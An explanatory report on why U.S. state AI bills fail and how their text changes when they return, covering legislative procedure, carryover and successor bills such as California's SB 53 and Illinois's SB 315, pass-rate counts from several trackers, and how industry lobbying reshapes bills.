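# Why AI bills fail and how their content changes when they return

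## How a bill passes or dies, and how two versions can be compared

A bill is a proposed law. In the absence of federal legislation, U.S. rules for the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have so far come from state bills, according to the law firm Cooley's briefing *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). State legislators introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025, and 145 became law, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* by MultiState, a company that tracks legislation for clients. MultiState counts broadly, including, for example, a bill to set up a study committee and a bill on self-driving cars.

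Some failed bills return in a later year or in another state, often with different text. It can be hard to tell whether the new text requires more or less of AI companies. To judge this, it helps to know when in the legislative process a bill's text changes and what to compare.

### From introduction to the governor's desk

The route is much the same in every state, and California's will serve as the example. Anyone can have the idea for a law, but only a member of the legislature can introduce the bill. California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill* gives the limit as 35 bills per member in each two-year session. (A session is the period, usually one or two years, in which a legislature can pass the bills before it.)

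A bill starts in either the 80-member Assembly or the 40-member Senate, which sends it to a committee that handles its subject. The committee holds a hearing for supporters and opponents and may amend the text before voting. Approval takes a majority of all the committee's members, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote. According to Chris Micheli's *CA Legislative Explainer* (2024), about 80% of bills then go to a second committee, which looks at what they would cost and can stop them.

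The full chamber then votes on the bill in a floor vote. An ordinary bill needs 41 votes in the Assembly or 21 in the Senate. A bill that requires money or takes effect immediately needs 54 in the Assembly or 27 in the Senate.

The bill then goes through the same steps in the other chamber, with a subject committee, a cost committee and a floor vote. Legislators typically amend the bill again at this stage, according to the California Budget Center, and if they do, the first chamber must vote on whether to accept the changes. This "concurrence" vote can be on a very different bill from the one the chamber first passed. SB 53, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models, passed the Senate 37–0 in 2025. An analysis that September by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed thirteen ways in which later amendments had narrowed the bill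 that went back to the Senate.

A bill that passes both chambers goes to the governor, who can sign it, veto it or do nothing. In California, if the governor does nothing, the bill becomes law, normally after 12 days. For bills that reach the governor at the end of a two-year session, the deadline is September 30, according to the constitutional text in Justia's *California Constitution*. Most states have some version of this rule. MultiState's *2026 Legislative Session Dates* lists eleven states where a governor can kill a bill by leaving it unsigned after the legislature adjourns, which is called a pocket veto.

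A California governor who vetoes a bill returns it with any objections, and the legislature can override the veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. States differ on what happens when the veto comes after the legislature has adjourned. Virginia requires a special session to consider such vetoes, and Idaho does not let the legislature override them.

### How a bill lapses

Most bills that fail never lose a vote. They get no hearing, stall in committee, or miss a deadline. MultiState describes the usual end as a gradual petering out. Many states have a crossover deadline, the date by which a bill must have passed the chamber where it started. The final deadline is the end of the session, when every unfinished bill lapses automatically.

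The time a bill has to pass depends on the state. New Mexico's 2026 session lasted 30 days, while the legislatures of Michigan, New Jersey, Ohio and Pennsylvania sit all year, according to the chart in MultiState's *2027 Legislative Session Dates*. A Colorado bill passes or fails within its session and cannot carry over to the next under the same number, according to Colorado Senate Republicans' *Suspending Legislative Rules During the "Last Three Days" of a Session*. A sponsor whose bill fails there in May has to introduce a new one in January to try again. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so a bill that failed there in 2025 has to wait for 2027.

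California and New York have two-year sessions. In New York, a bill that has not become law by the end of the first year keeps its number and returns automatically in the second, according to the New York City Bar Association's *New York State Legislative Process*. After the second year, its sponsor has to reintroduce it. About half of the states allow some carryover of this kind.

Californians call a carried-over bill a "two-year bill". According to the California Globe, sometimes the bill's author chooses to wait, and sometimes the bill has missed a deadline. Guidance from the Maine Legislature lists more constructive reasons. A bill may be carried over because its subject is unusually complex, or because a committee wants the interested parties to work out a compromise between sessions.

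Legislators offer carrying a bill over as consolation to disappointed supporters, but Beth Fukumoto (2023), a former Hawaii legislator, writes that only a handful of carried-over bills finally pass. That is one insider's impression, not a count, but the California calendar gives some reason to believe it. A bill carried over from the first year generally cannot move before January of the second, and it can go no further if it is still in its first chamber on January 31, so it has about a month to get out. A bill that has already crossed to the second chamber has until the end of August, after which the state constitution forbids passing anything except a few categories, such as urgent measures. The session formally ends at midnight on November 30, according to the California State Assembly's *California's Legislature*.

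A bill that misses a deadline may still survive, though, if the chamber's leaders want it. Iowa legislators revive dead bills by sending them to the tax and spending committees, which are exempt from the usual deadlines. In Illinois, the 2026 crossover date was April 17, but the Senate twice extended the deadline for an AI safety bill, SB 315, which left the chamber on May 21. The action history in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows both extensions.

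### Four things people mean by "the bill came back"

The phrase covers four different events, and the text changes by a different mechanism in each.

The simplest case is the carried-over bill, which keeps its number within the same session. Its content can still change, as SB 315 in Illinois shows. Don Harmon, the president of the Illinois Senate, filed it in January 2025. The version published by the Illinois General Assembly (2025) was ten lines long and changed the short title of a law on predatory lending, apparently by adding a second "the". Illinois legislators call this a shell bill. Leaders file such bills, with trivial changes, as placeholders for laws that nobody has yet written, as The Caucus Blog (2025) explains. The state requires three readings on three different days in each chamber, and a shell bill can get some of them done early. SB 315 had its first two Senate readings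 and an 11–0 committee vote before it contained anything about AI.

It then sat untouched from April 2025 until May 2026. On May 11 Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the first of four amendments, which together turned it into the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. By May 29 the bill had passed both chambers, by 52–5 and 110–0. It was formally a carried-over bill, but almost nothing except its number remained from the original.

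A successor bill is a new bill with the same purpose as one that failed, from the same sponsor or coalition. For example, SB 53 is the successor to SB 1047. California state senator Scott Wiener sponsored both bills, which concern frontier models, the largest and most capable AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and convened a working group, which reported in June 2025. SB 53 was meant to put the group's recommendations into law, and the Assembly committee called it "much narrower than its predecessor". The sponsor of a successor bill can drop or add anything, and after a veto usually has the governor's objections to work from.

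A law that has already passed can also return to the legislature through an amendment. New York has a distinctive version, the chapter amendment, in which the governor signs a bill on condition that the legislature later passes a second bill changing the first. *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023), a guide from Reinvent Albany, a group that campaigns for open government in the state, gives a hypothetical example in which the legislature votes to cut the limit on campaign donations from $18,000 to $2,000. The governor dislikes the cut but wants to avoid the bad publicity of a veto, so signs the bill in return for a promise to set the limit at $12,000.

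The original text is law until the second bill takes effect. The parties negotiate in private, and the promise has no legal force, although Reinvent Albany knows of no chapter amendment that was stopped or vetoed. New York's frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, went through this process. Legislators approved it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes with them. She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026.

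Finally, people say that a bill is back when a similar one appears in another state. The new bill borrows ideas or wording from the earlier one but need not share its sponsor. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Illinois act, SB 315, as modeled in significant part on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. SB 315 therefore fits two of these descriptions, since its number marks it as a carried-over bill and its content resembles laws in other states.

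### The provisions that recur

The same few provisions recur in AI bills, and much of the argument over reintroduced bills is about which of them stay in.

A safety framework is a developer's published document on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. California and New York both require one from large frontier developers, meaning companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. In both states the framework must cover "catastrophic" risks, where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. An example is a model giving expert help with a biological weapon. The California law requires a company to describe its precautions and then follow them, but it sets no standard for how good they must be.

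An impact assessment is a written analysis of the harm or discrimination a system may cause, done by the system's developer or user. Impact assessments are typical of bills on automated decision systems, which are software whose scores or recommendations make or shape decisions about people in areas such as hiring, lending or housing.

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent a named harm. It goes further than a duty to publish, because a company could describe its precautions honestly even if they weren't reasonable. A bill's wording can suggest a duty of care that its penalties don't enforce. The opening findings of New York's chapter amendment, as published on the New York State Senate website, mention developers "taking due care", but the fines are for missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents, and breaches of the company's own framework.

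A third-party audit is a check of a developer's model or compliance by an independent body. California and New York require large developers to explain how they use outside assessors. Illinois requires them to hire one every year from 2028. The law firm Latham & Watkins says the other two states have no equivalent requirement.

Incident reporting rules require a developer to tell a public office when something has gone seriously wrong. California gives developers 15 days to report and New York gives them 72 hours, but both shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Whistleblower protections forbid a company to punish staff who report dangers or violations. Versions of a bill can differ in who counts as staff, as when late amendments to SB 53 removed contractors.

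A private right of action lets a harmed person, and not only a public official, sue under a law. Without one, the state's attorney general usually enforces the law. The New York and Illinois laws both expressly exclude a private right of action.

### Comparing two versions in five parts

This report uses its own scheme to compare versions of a bill. It splits a bill into five parts: who is covered, what they must do, who checks compliance, who enforces it and with what penalty, and when it takes effect. A version narrows a part if it covers fewer actors or demands less of them, and strengthens it if it covers more actors or demands more.

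Take an invented bill. Version 1 fails, and version 2 appears the following year.

| Part | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Every AI developer active in the state, say 300 companies | Developers with revenue above $500 million, say 6 companies | Narrower |
| What they must do | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The same | None |
| Who checks | Nobody outside the company | An independent auditor, every year, who reports to the attorney general | Stronger |
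| Who enforces, with what penalty | The attorney general, with fines up to $1 million; harmed people can also sue | The attorney general only, with the same fines | Narrower |
| When it starts | In one year | In one year | None |

Suppose a company with twenty employees sells software that wrongly rejects a woman's loan application because the company skipped checks it had promised in its own framework. She can sue under version 1, but version 2 does not cover the company.

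Suppose one of the six giants promises to test every model for its ability to help build weapons, then releases one without the test. Nobody has been harmed yet, so no victim can bring a case, and under version 1 the lapse could stay secret for years. Under version 2, an auditor should find it within a year, and the attorney general can ask a court to fine the company.

Version 2 is weaker for the loan applicant, but it may well be the better law for someone whose main fear is a disaster caused by one of the biggest models. One version is stronger than another without qualification only when it requires at least as much on every part and more on at least one. If it is stronger on some parts and weaker on others, the overall verdict depends on how much weight each part gets, and people who disagree about the verdict often disagree about the weights. Counting the parts (two narrower, one stronger)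 doesn't settle it either, because six companies may account for nearly all of one danger and almost none of another, and an audit does little good if no one can act on its findings.

Whether a new version looks weaker or stricter also depends on what it is compared with. In Reinvent Albany's example, a $12,000 limit is weaker than the bill the legislature passed but stricter than the previous law. Both descriptions are accurate, and a governor and a disappointed sponsor will probably choose different ones.

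Real bills are sometimes easier to compare than the invented one. In the months before SB 53 passed, amendments raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, simplified the disclosures, removed a future requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. All of these changes loosened the bill, so "narrower" is a fair summary. New York's amendment of the RAISE Act is harder to summarize. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that it reduced the number of companies facing the heaviest obligations but left the core transparency requirements largely intact.

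The amount of text that changed between two versions is a poor guide to how much a bill's strength changed, though shared wording is useful evidence of which legislature copied from which. The tenfold cut in SB 53's maximum fine amounts to deleting a zero. SB 53 also gained exemptions for losses in share value, lawful federal activity, and risks from information that is already public, which lengthened the bill while narrowing what it covers. New York's chapter amendment repeals the entire article that the original act created and replaces it with a new one. A word-by-word comparison would mark every line as changed, including the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists among the provisions that survived.

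Official documents can mislead someone comparing two versions of a bill. Illinois bills strike through deletions and underscore additions, but these marks show changes to existing law, not changes since the bill's previous version, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Using the Illinois Legislation Site*. The same page warns that the synopsis printed above a final text describes the bill as introduced. For SB 315, that synopsis would describe a technical change to the title of a lending law.

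## How many AI bills fail, which kinds, and at what stage

State legislators introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025, and 144 became law, a pass rate of 12%, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. The company's online tracker lists one more law. Most bills on most subjects fail, and MultiState puts the average pass rate for all state bills at under 15%. AI bills did slightly better than that in 2024, when 99 of 635 passed. In 2025 the number of AI bills nearly doubled, while the number of laws grew by less than half.

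### Why the counts differ

Other groups' totals for the same year are very different. *The State of State AI*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, a data privacy nonprofit, covers only bills likely to create duties for private companies that build or use AI. *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), written for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, uses Brookings' own tracker. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) reports the laws counted by the Center on Technology Policy at New York University (NYU). *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, gives round numbers.

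| Who counted | What the count covers | Bills in 2025 | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | Anything related to AI | 1,208 | 144 |
| Jamison and Palacios Figueroa | AI-related bills | Over 1,000 | About 100, in 38 states |
| Denford and colleagues | Bills in the Brookings tracker, up to October 20 | 386 | Given by theme only |
| Future of Privacy Forum | Bills likely to affect private AI companies | 210 | 20 |
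| Babwah Brennen | AI laws, with data center laws counted separately | Laws only | 159, in 46 states |

Most of the gap comes from different definitions of an AI bill. MultiState includes facial recognition, budget items for AI investment and bills declaring a "right to compute". The Forum leaves out elections, housing, public education and changes to criminal law. Leaving out criminal law probably removes many bills on deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people).

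Counts of AI bills that affect industry can differ even when they come from the same database. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) tracked 1,033 AI bills in 2025. Gluck, Do and Rice (2025), in the data supplement to *The State of State AI*, classed about 30% of them, or roughly 300, as putting an obligation on industry. But Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*, cite NCSL for 589 "private-sector" bills that year, up from 86 in 2023. The counts presumably differ because many bills concern companies without requiring anything of them.

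New York distorts the totals differently because its legislators often introduce a proposal as a pair of companion bills, one in each house. According to *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), MultiState counts such a pair as two bills when they are introduced but as one law if they pass. A proposal that becomes law therefore shows up as a 50% pass rate.

The Forum's figure of 20 out of 210, or about 9%, excludes measures that deal only with the government's own use of AI from the 20 but includes them in the 210. According to Gluck and colleagues, about 24% of the 210 bills put no obligation on industry. Without those bills, the total is about 160 and the rate rises to 12.5%.

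However, nine of the 20 had passed the legislature but were still awaiting a governor's decision when the Forum published its report in October 2025. Governor Newsom then vetoed three of them. The law firm Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) records the vetoes of SB 11, which called for consumer warnings about digital replicas, and AB 1064, on children's chatbots. The third was SB 7, on AI in the workplace. That leaves 17 laws, which is 8% of 210 or 11% of 160.

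A bill's chances also depend heavily on the state. *2026 State Session Recap Report* (van Erven, 2026), written for FiscalNote, a legislative data company, gives pass rates for bills on all subjects as of August 17, 2026. Colorado had enacted 70% of its bills and Minnesota 1%. The rate was 35% in California, 9% in New York, 8% in Illinois and 2% in Massachusetts, though California and Massachusetts were still in session. CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, names these four among the states most active on AI safeguards. So AI bills fail partly because legislators introduce many of them in states where most bills fail anyway.

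The same report shows how easily a small number of laws can look like a high failure rate. Bills on AI, privacy and online platforms made up only 2.1% of new laws in the 15 states that enacted the most, and van Erven concludes that comparatively few such bills have become law. But the report also puts the pass rate for every topic in those states between 20% and 36%. The small share must come mainly from digital bills being a small part of what these legislatures handle. (California is not one of the 15.)

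A scan reported in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) found 558 federal bills with AI in their titles since 2015, of which 14 (2.5%) became law.

### The figures for 2026

By July 1, 2026, states had enacted 109 AI laws that year, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025, according to Babwah Brennen. The number of states enacting them fell more sharply, from 39 to 29. Federal pressure on states may be one reason. However, ten of the 21 states that had not yet enacted an AI law that year were still in session, including California, which went on to enact several.

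The NYU center publishes its full-year count each December. The count rose by 38 laws in the second half of 2025, and the same percentage growth in the second half of 2026 would bring that year's total to about 143. CCIA announced its annual review on December 1 without giving a total.

The number of bills has kept growing. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, by the startup lobbying group Engine, counts over 1,500 AI bills in 45 states. If that count and the estimate of 143 laws are about right, the pass rate for 2026 will be under 10%. This is a rough guess because the two figures come from different sources that use different definitions.

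### Which kinds get through

Only 28 of the 144 laws enacted in 2025 place requirements on private companies that develop or use AI, according to MultiState. Of the rest, 67, or nearly half of the total, address deepfakes. Another 27 contain no mandates, such as a Mississippi law on a study task force. The other 22 apply only to public bodies. California, for example, now requires police agencies to disclose when AI wrote any part of a report.

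If about 30% of MultiState's 1,208 bills would have put obligations on industry, as in the NCSL data, then 28 of some 360 such bills became law, or about 8%. This is in line with the Forum's corrected figures. Bills that bind companies therefore appear to pass less often than AI bills in general, though not far less often. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* (2026) lists only 27 state measures with implications for private AI companies from 2023 through 2025, in 14 states.

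The laws that do bind companies tend to be narrow. MultiState's November 2025 review counted 26 of them, 15 of which cover companies using AI in one trade or setting. Nebraska's LB 77, a typical example, bars health insurers' reviewers from denying care solely on the output of an algorithm. Four of the 26 set broad rules for developers, including California's SB 53 and Texas's HB 149. Texas legislators removed many of HB 149's private-sector requirements before it passed. Legislators elsewhere introduced about a dozen broad bills on companies that use AI, and none of those aimed at algorithmic discrimination became law.

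One might conclude that a sponsor should write a narrow bill. MultiState's mid-2025 review, MultiState's *Despite Narrow Focus, AI Bills Stall in State Legislatures*, is a useful check on that idea. It follows three narrow subjects:

| Subject | Bills | States | Progress by mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in insurance decisions | 65 | 26 | 1 signed, 54 still in their first chamber |
| Software that sets rents | 51 | 23 | None signed, 1 vetoed |
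| AI in employment | 43 | 14 | 1 signed |

A few more bills passed later. The November review includes three insurance laws and a New York law against software that helps landlords coordinate rents, but none of these subjects came near the 12% average. The one employment law, also from New York, replaced a requirement for impact assessments of the state's own hiring systems with a duty to publish a list of those systems.

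A bill's chances of passing may depend more on what it requires than on how many subjects it covers. The Forum found that eight of the measures that passed in 2025 require companies or professionals to tell people when they are dealing with AI or subject to its decisions. Compared with 2024, legislators moved away from impact assessments and similar duties. Those that remained usually took a soft form, such as a legal defense for companies that had followed certain practices.

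Chatbot bills fit this pattern. By Babwah Brennen's count, California and New York were the only states to enact companion-chatbot laws in 2025. In the first half of 2026, legislators introduced more than 100 chatbot bills and enacted 14, in both Democratic-led and Republican-led states. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) similarly lists nearly 100 bills. Most of the new laws build on those in California and New York, which require warnings that the chatbot is not human and precautions against self-harm. A pass rate of about 14%, with several legislatures still meeting, is high for bills that regulate private companies.

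Among the bills that Gluck and colleagues tracked, those with a Republican sponsor were about twice as likely to pass. Democrats sponsored 75% of the bills but only about 60% of those that passed. This is weak evidence that legislators prefer Republican ideas about AI, because the two parties introduce different kinds of bills. Government oversight and strategy, a category that includes task forces and investment programs, accounted for about 43% of Republican bills and 27% of Democratic ones. Many Democratic bills also come from states such as New York, where few bills of any kind pass.

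### The Brookings study

In a study of why some states pass AI bills and others do not, Denford and colleagues found 386 bills, at least one in every state, and grouped them into three themes. "Responsible governance", which includes how the government manages its own operations, was the smallest theme, with 114 bills, but had the highest pass rate, at 38.6% (44 bills). "Transparency and trust" was the largest, and 15.5% of its bills passed. "Protection of the individual", which includes the use of AI in health care decisions, had the lowest pass rate.

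That ordering is credible because it matches MultiState's finding that a third of the year's laws either contained no mandates or bound only public bodies. One suggested explanation is that governance bills pass because they build institutions and meet little ideological resistance.

The second half of the study examines the states themselves, using qualitative comparative analysis. This method searches for combinations of factors that states with the same result have in common, whereas a more familiar statistical study would estimate how much each factor, such as income, raises or lowers the pass rate on average. The study scored each state on six conditions: income per person, success in reducing poverty, the skills of the workforce, the strength of the business environment, the governor's party and how the state's voters lean.

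The conditions under which bills fail are not necessarily the opposite of those under which they pass, so the study separately analyzes states where bills did not pass, states where bills did not fail and states where bills were still active. Not passing was associated with a weak business environment, a less educated workforce, or the combination of high incomes and Democratic-leaning voters. A less common combination was a Democratic governor and Republican-leaning voters.

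The paper concludes that richer states have more failed bills and a higher failure rate, which it attributes to crowded legislative calendars. Bills also fail more often in more educated states, and the paper argues that this is because legislators there write more ambitious and technical bills that divide the interested parties. It finds fewer failures in states with strong business environments and in states that have reduced poverty.

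These conclusions are less certain than the pass rates. Six conditions, each present or absent, make 64 possible combinations, but there are only 50 states, so some combinations have no state and others may have only one or two.

A bigger difficulty is that the study probably counts many dead bills as active. Its data stop on October 20, 2025. In the governance theme, 64 bills were still active on that date and 44 had passed, which leaves only six failures. In the transparency theme, 80% were active and fewer than 5% had failed. Yet MultiState noted a month later that only seven states were still in session, so most of the "active" bills must have been in legislatures that had already adjourned. Some of them could carry over into 2026, but 21 of the states with two-year sessions do not allow carryover, and unfinished bills there died when the 2025 session ended. If so, the study's "failures"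 are an unusual minority of bills that a legislature had formally killed.

The six conditions also leave out the legislatures' own rules. Leary, Stockwell and Garlick (2020), in *State Legislative Rules Shape Bill Advancement and Passage Rates*, tracked 1,058,684 state bills from 2009 to 2018. Bills were more likely to reach a floor vote, and to become law, in the 15 states that cap how many bills a member or chamber can introduce. More bills died before reaching the floor in states where the majority party controls the calendar. These differences in rules could easily be mistaken for differences between rich and poor states.

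The paper marks its guesses with phrases such as "we suspect" and "we speculate". It suggests that AI bills stall in rich Democratic states because powerful technology companies resist regulation, and that fewer bills fail in business-friendly states because companies help to improve the drafting. Both may be true, but a theory that uses industry influence to explain both stalled and successful bills is hard to test. A low failure rate also doesn't show how much the bills still required when they passed.

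Data from other trackers show that one claim in the article is wrong. It reports that in an earlier analysis by the same team, bills against nonconsensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material were the most common, but none had become law at the time. By mid-2025, Governor Jared Polis of Colorado had signed SB 288, which lets people sue over AI-generated depictions of them and extends the state's definition of sexually exploitative material to computer-generated images. Texas enacted SB 441, which requires websites and apps to take down sexual deepfakes within 72 hours of a reasonable request. MultiState had counted 65 deepfake laws by November, though not all of them concern sexual images.

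According to the same recap, employment was the only area where a significant percentage of bills had become law, but MultiState had found that one of 43 employment bills became law. The Brookings tracker may define the category differently, but the planned repeat of the study with data from the 2026 sessions should start by checking these two figures.

### Where bills stop

The Forum's lists show roughly how far the 210 bills affecting private companies got. Between 30 and 40 passed at least one chamber. Twenty-one passed both, including HB 2094, a Virginia bill on high-risk AI that Governor Glenn Youngkin had already vetoed. Seventeen became law. The number that passed one chamber may be somewhat low, since the Forum lists only the bills it considers notable. Still, about four in five bills appear never to have left the chamber where they started. The proportion was similar for MultiState's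 insurance bills, 54 of 65 of which did not get past their first chamber.

These tallies do not separate bills that never got a hearing from bills that a committee voted down. Some sponsors never expected a hearing. Reinvent Albany's *One in Nine Bills Introduced by NYS Legislature Becomes Law* (2025) found that about half of the bills in New York's 2023–24 session had a sponsor in only one house, so they had no chance of becoming law. Legislators introduce such bills to satisfy donors or constituents, or to get press coverage. Overall, 11% of that session's bills became law.

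In California, the Appropriations Committees of the Assembly and the Senate each put bills that would cost the state more than a certain amount on a list called the suspense file. Each committee decides its whole list in one sitting, shortly before the deadline for sending bills to the floor. A bill that is held usually dies, and members do not have to explain the decision. The procedure is meant to weigh costs, but it also lets legislators stop a controversial bill without a recorded argument about its merits.

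LAist's *California lawmakers kill plans to curb AI-manipulated prices* reports on the suspense file of late August 2025, when the two committees ruled on hundreds of bills, more than 30 of them about technology and AI. They killed bills to stop software from setting apartment rents and other prices, and a bill to make data centers disclose their energy use. They delayed until 2026 a bill requiring independent AI auditors to register with the state and one requiring human oversight of AI at critical infrastructure such as dams.

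Fewer bills died than the headline suggests. LAist names more bills that survived than bills that failed, and the survivors include SB 53, a set of bills on AI at work and several on chatbots and children. But the committees narrowed some of them. They limited a bill on the use of personal data in pricing to grocery stores, and removed a workers' appeals process from one of the workplace bills. In a bill requiring warning labels on social media, they shrank the label, removed the right of private citizens to sue and delayed the start date. A suspense file hearing can therefore narrow a bill on three of the five parts of the comparison used here in a single afternoon, with no public debate.

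There is no published rate for how often the suspense file stops AI bills. A post on LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, reports that 17 privacy and AI bills got through the Appropriations Committees around the May 15 deadline in 2026, but that count leaves out the bills that failed.

A bill that has passed one chamber is less likely to pass the second in states with longer sessions, better-paid legislators and more staff. *Bicameralism Hinges on Legislative Professionalism* (Brown and Garlick, 2023) found this in a study of over 180,000 bills in 44 states. Utah's legislators have seven weeks and no personal staff to get through hundreds of bills, and in both chambers they spend much less time on the other chamber's bills than on their own. Legislators in California, New York and Massachusetts have time to examine the other chamber's bills, amend them and use them as bargaining chips. Several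 of the Forum's bills stopped in the second chamber in 2025, including SB 420 and AB 1018 in California, both on automated decisions.

The evidence is mixed on whether political division also causes bills to fail. *Describing the Data*, a chapter on state legislatures, reports that about a quarter of bills pass where one party controls both chambers, while nearly 90% fail where control is split. Brown and Garlick, however, found that ideological distance between the chambers had only a modest effect on how often the second chamber agreed to a bill the first had passed. Perhaps bills that divide the parties seldom get far enough for the second chamber to reject them.

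End-of-session deadlines account for the most recorded failures, but the bills that fail then have usually been stalled for a long time. Withdrawals by the author are even harder to identify, because no published tally counts them separately and a bill that its author has quietly stopped pushing looks the same in the record as one that a committee ignored.

Vetoes, by contrast, are rare and easy to count. Governors vetoed four of the 21 bills on the Forum's lists that passed both chambers in 2025. That is nearly one in five of the bills that passed, but only about 2% of the 210 introduced. The lists leave out housing bills, so the four vetoes don't include Polis's veto of Colorado's HB 1004, a ban on rent-setting algorithms. In his veto message, Polis agreed that landlords should not use such software to inflate rents artificially, but worried that the bill would also outlaw legitimate software.

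Vetoes get far more attention than their number would suggest, perhaps because governors have to explain them, while bills often die in committee without explanation.

A bill can fail while its contents become law. LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made* reports research on "hitchhikers", bills in Congress whose text legislators insert whole into another bill that passes. They make up about half of all enactments. State AI proposals can become law the same way. New York enacted its 2025 rules for AI companions as part of the state budget, S 3008. Any standalone bill with the same purpose would count as a failure in the statistics, although its sponsor got what they wanted. The failure rate for AI proposals is therefore somewhat lower than the rate for AI bills, but nobody appears to have measured the difference.

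### Whether bills do better when they return

Political scientists have studied reintroduced bills mostly in the U.S. House of Representatives. *The Legislative Recycling Bin* (González-Aller 2018) examined bills from 1979 to 2015 and counted a bill as "recycled" if it had been before the House in an earlier Congress or would come back in a later one. A substantial share of bills were recycled, and they were less likely to succeed than others.

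Returning bills can pass at a lower rate even if trying again helps, because they are the ones that failed before and so are harder to pass than average. In a hypothetical legislature with 100 bills, 20 are easy, with a 50% chance each of passing, and 80 are hard, with a 5% chance. In the first session, 10 easy bills and 4 hard ones pass, for a rate of 14%. The sponsors bring back the other 86. If the second attempt raises a hard bill's chance from 5% to 8%, about 5 of the 10 remaining easy bills and 6 of the 76 hard ones pass, for a rate of 13%.

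Measuring the benefit of reintroducing a bill requires comparing returning bills with equally difficult bills on their first attempt, which is hard because sponsors choose which bills to bring back. *Bill Reintroduction in the U.S. House* (2025) examines that choice for bills from 2003 to 2023, using software that detects reused text to match each bill with its successor. Members were more likely to reintroduce a bill if it had many cosponsors, especially ones who had joined early or sat on the relevant committee, or if it had drawn public and media attention.

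Returning bills have more support than the ones sponsors give up on, but González-Aller's result suggests that this is not usually enough for them to pass. Some sponsors also have other goals. González-Aller followed one proposal in detail, the Health Equity and Accountability Act, and found that the motives for reintroducing it went beyond getting it passed. A bill can keep attention on an issue or show supporters that someone is working on it, so counting such bills as failed attempts at lawmaking understates the value of reintroducing them.

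None of this research covers state AI bills, and state legislatures work differently. In Hawaii, a bill can carry over into the second year of a session, but legislators customarily introduce a new one instead, according to Civil Beat (2024), a Hawaii news outlet. One proposal there became law in 2023 after ten years and ten different bills. Counting each bill separately would give that proposal a 10% pass rate, even though it eventually became law.

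A few well-known AI bills run counter to the House research. SB 53, for example, became law within a year of its predecessor's veto. But these bills are remembered because they became law, so they don't show how many successor bills also failed.

Tracking failed AI bills across sessions would require a dataset that links each bill to its successor, and there appears to be no public one. The trackers publish totals by year, so a successor counts as a new bill. *AI-Voyager* (2026), a searchable collection of AI legislation and policy documents, comes closer because it keeps successive versions of the same bill, with an average of 2.3 versions for each state bill. That would help a researcher see how a bill changed before it died, but the researcher would still have to link it to a different bill in a later session.

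The text-matching used for the House could do part of that job. It works well when a sponsor copies most of the old bill but badly when the sponsor rewrites it, as tends to happen after a veto. Matching by bill number would be worse, as the history of SB 315 in Illinois shows.

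## How industry testimony and lobbying change a bill

Legislators often amend a bill because someone asked them to, and many requests to amend AI bills come from companies and their trade associations. Some requests leave a detailed public record and others leave none, which limits what anyone can learn about their effect.

### How a request reaches the sponsor

Testimony at a committee hearing is the most visible way for industry to influence a bill, but the official record of it can lack detail. In May 2025 a Colorado Senate committee heard SB 25-318, a bill to loosen the state's AI law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB25-318* (2025) lists each witness's name, organization and position, and each committee member's vote, but not what the witnesses argued.

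Colorado lobbyists also register a position on each bill they work on, and the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy reproduces the list in *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections* (2025). The positions are "supporting", "opposing", "amending" (wanting changes) and "monitoring", with no reasons given. The state's police chiefs and the lawyers who represent workers against employers both registered as opposing SB 318, presumably for different reasons.

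Letters leave a better record in California, where committee staff quote them in a written analysis before the vote. One such analysis, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), covers a bill that would have required developers to test automated decision systems for discrimination and organizations using those systems to notify the people affected. It lists more than 50 supporters and more than 60 opponents. Many of the opponents, including hospitals, insurers, dentists and the University of California, do not sell AI.

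The committee quoted each main objection and then recorded what the bill's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had agreed to change. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce wanted her to delete the right to opt out of an automated decision, the required notices and the right to appeal. She deleted the opt-out and replaced the personal notice before a decision with a general one, but kept the right to appeal. The coalition also wanted her to remove the outside audits. She dropped them for organizations that use the systems. For developers, she delayed them until 2030 so that a market of auditors could form. The committee accepted this "despite the benefits of having this layer of oversight".

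Much of the drafting happens in private. A lobbyist sends the sponsor a redline, which is a copy of the bill with proposed deletions and insertions marked. Redlines seldom become public, so outsiders see an amendment without knowing who wrote it. The companies that had attacked SB 1047 in public raised their objections to SB 53 mostly in Senator Wiener's office, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.

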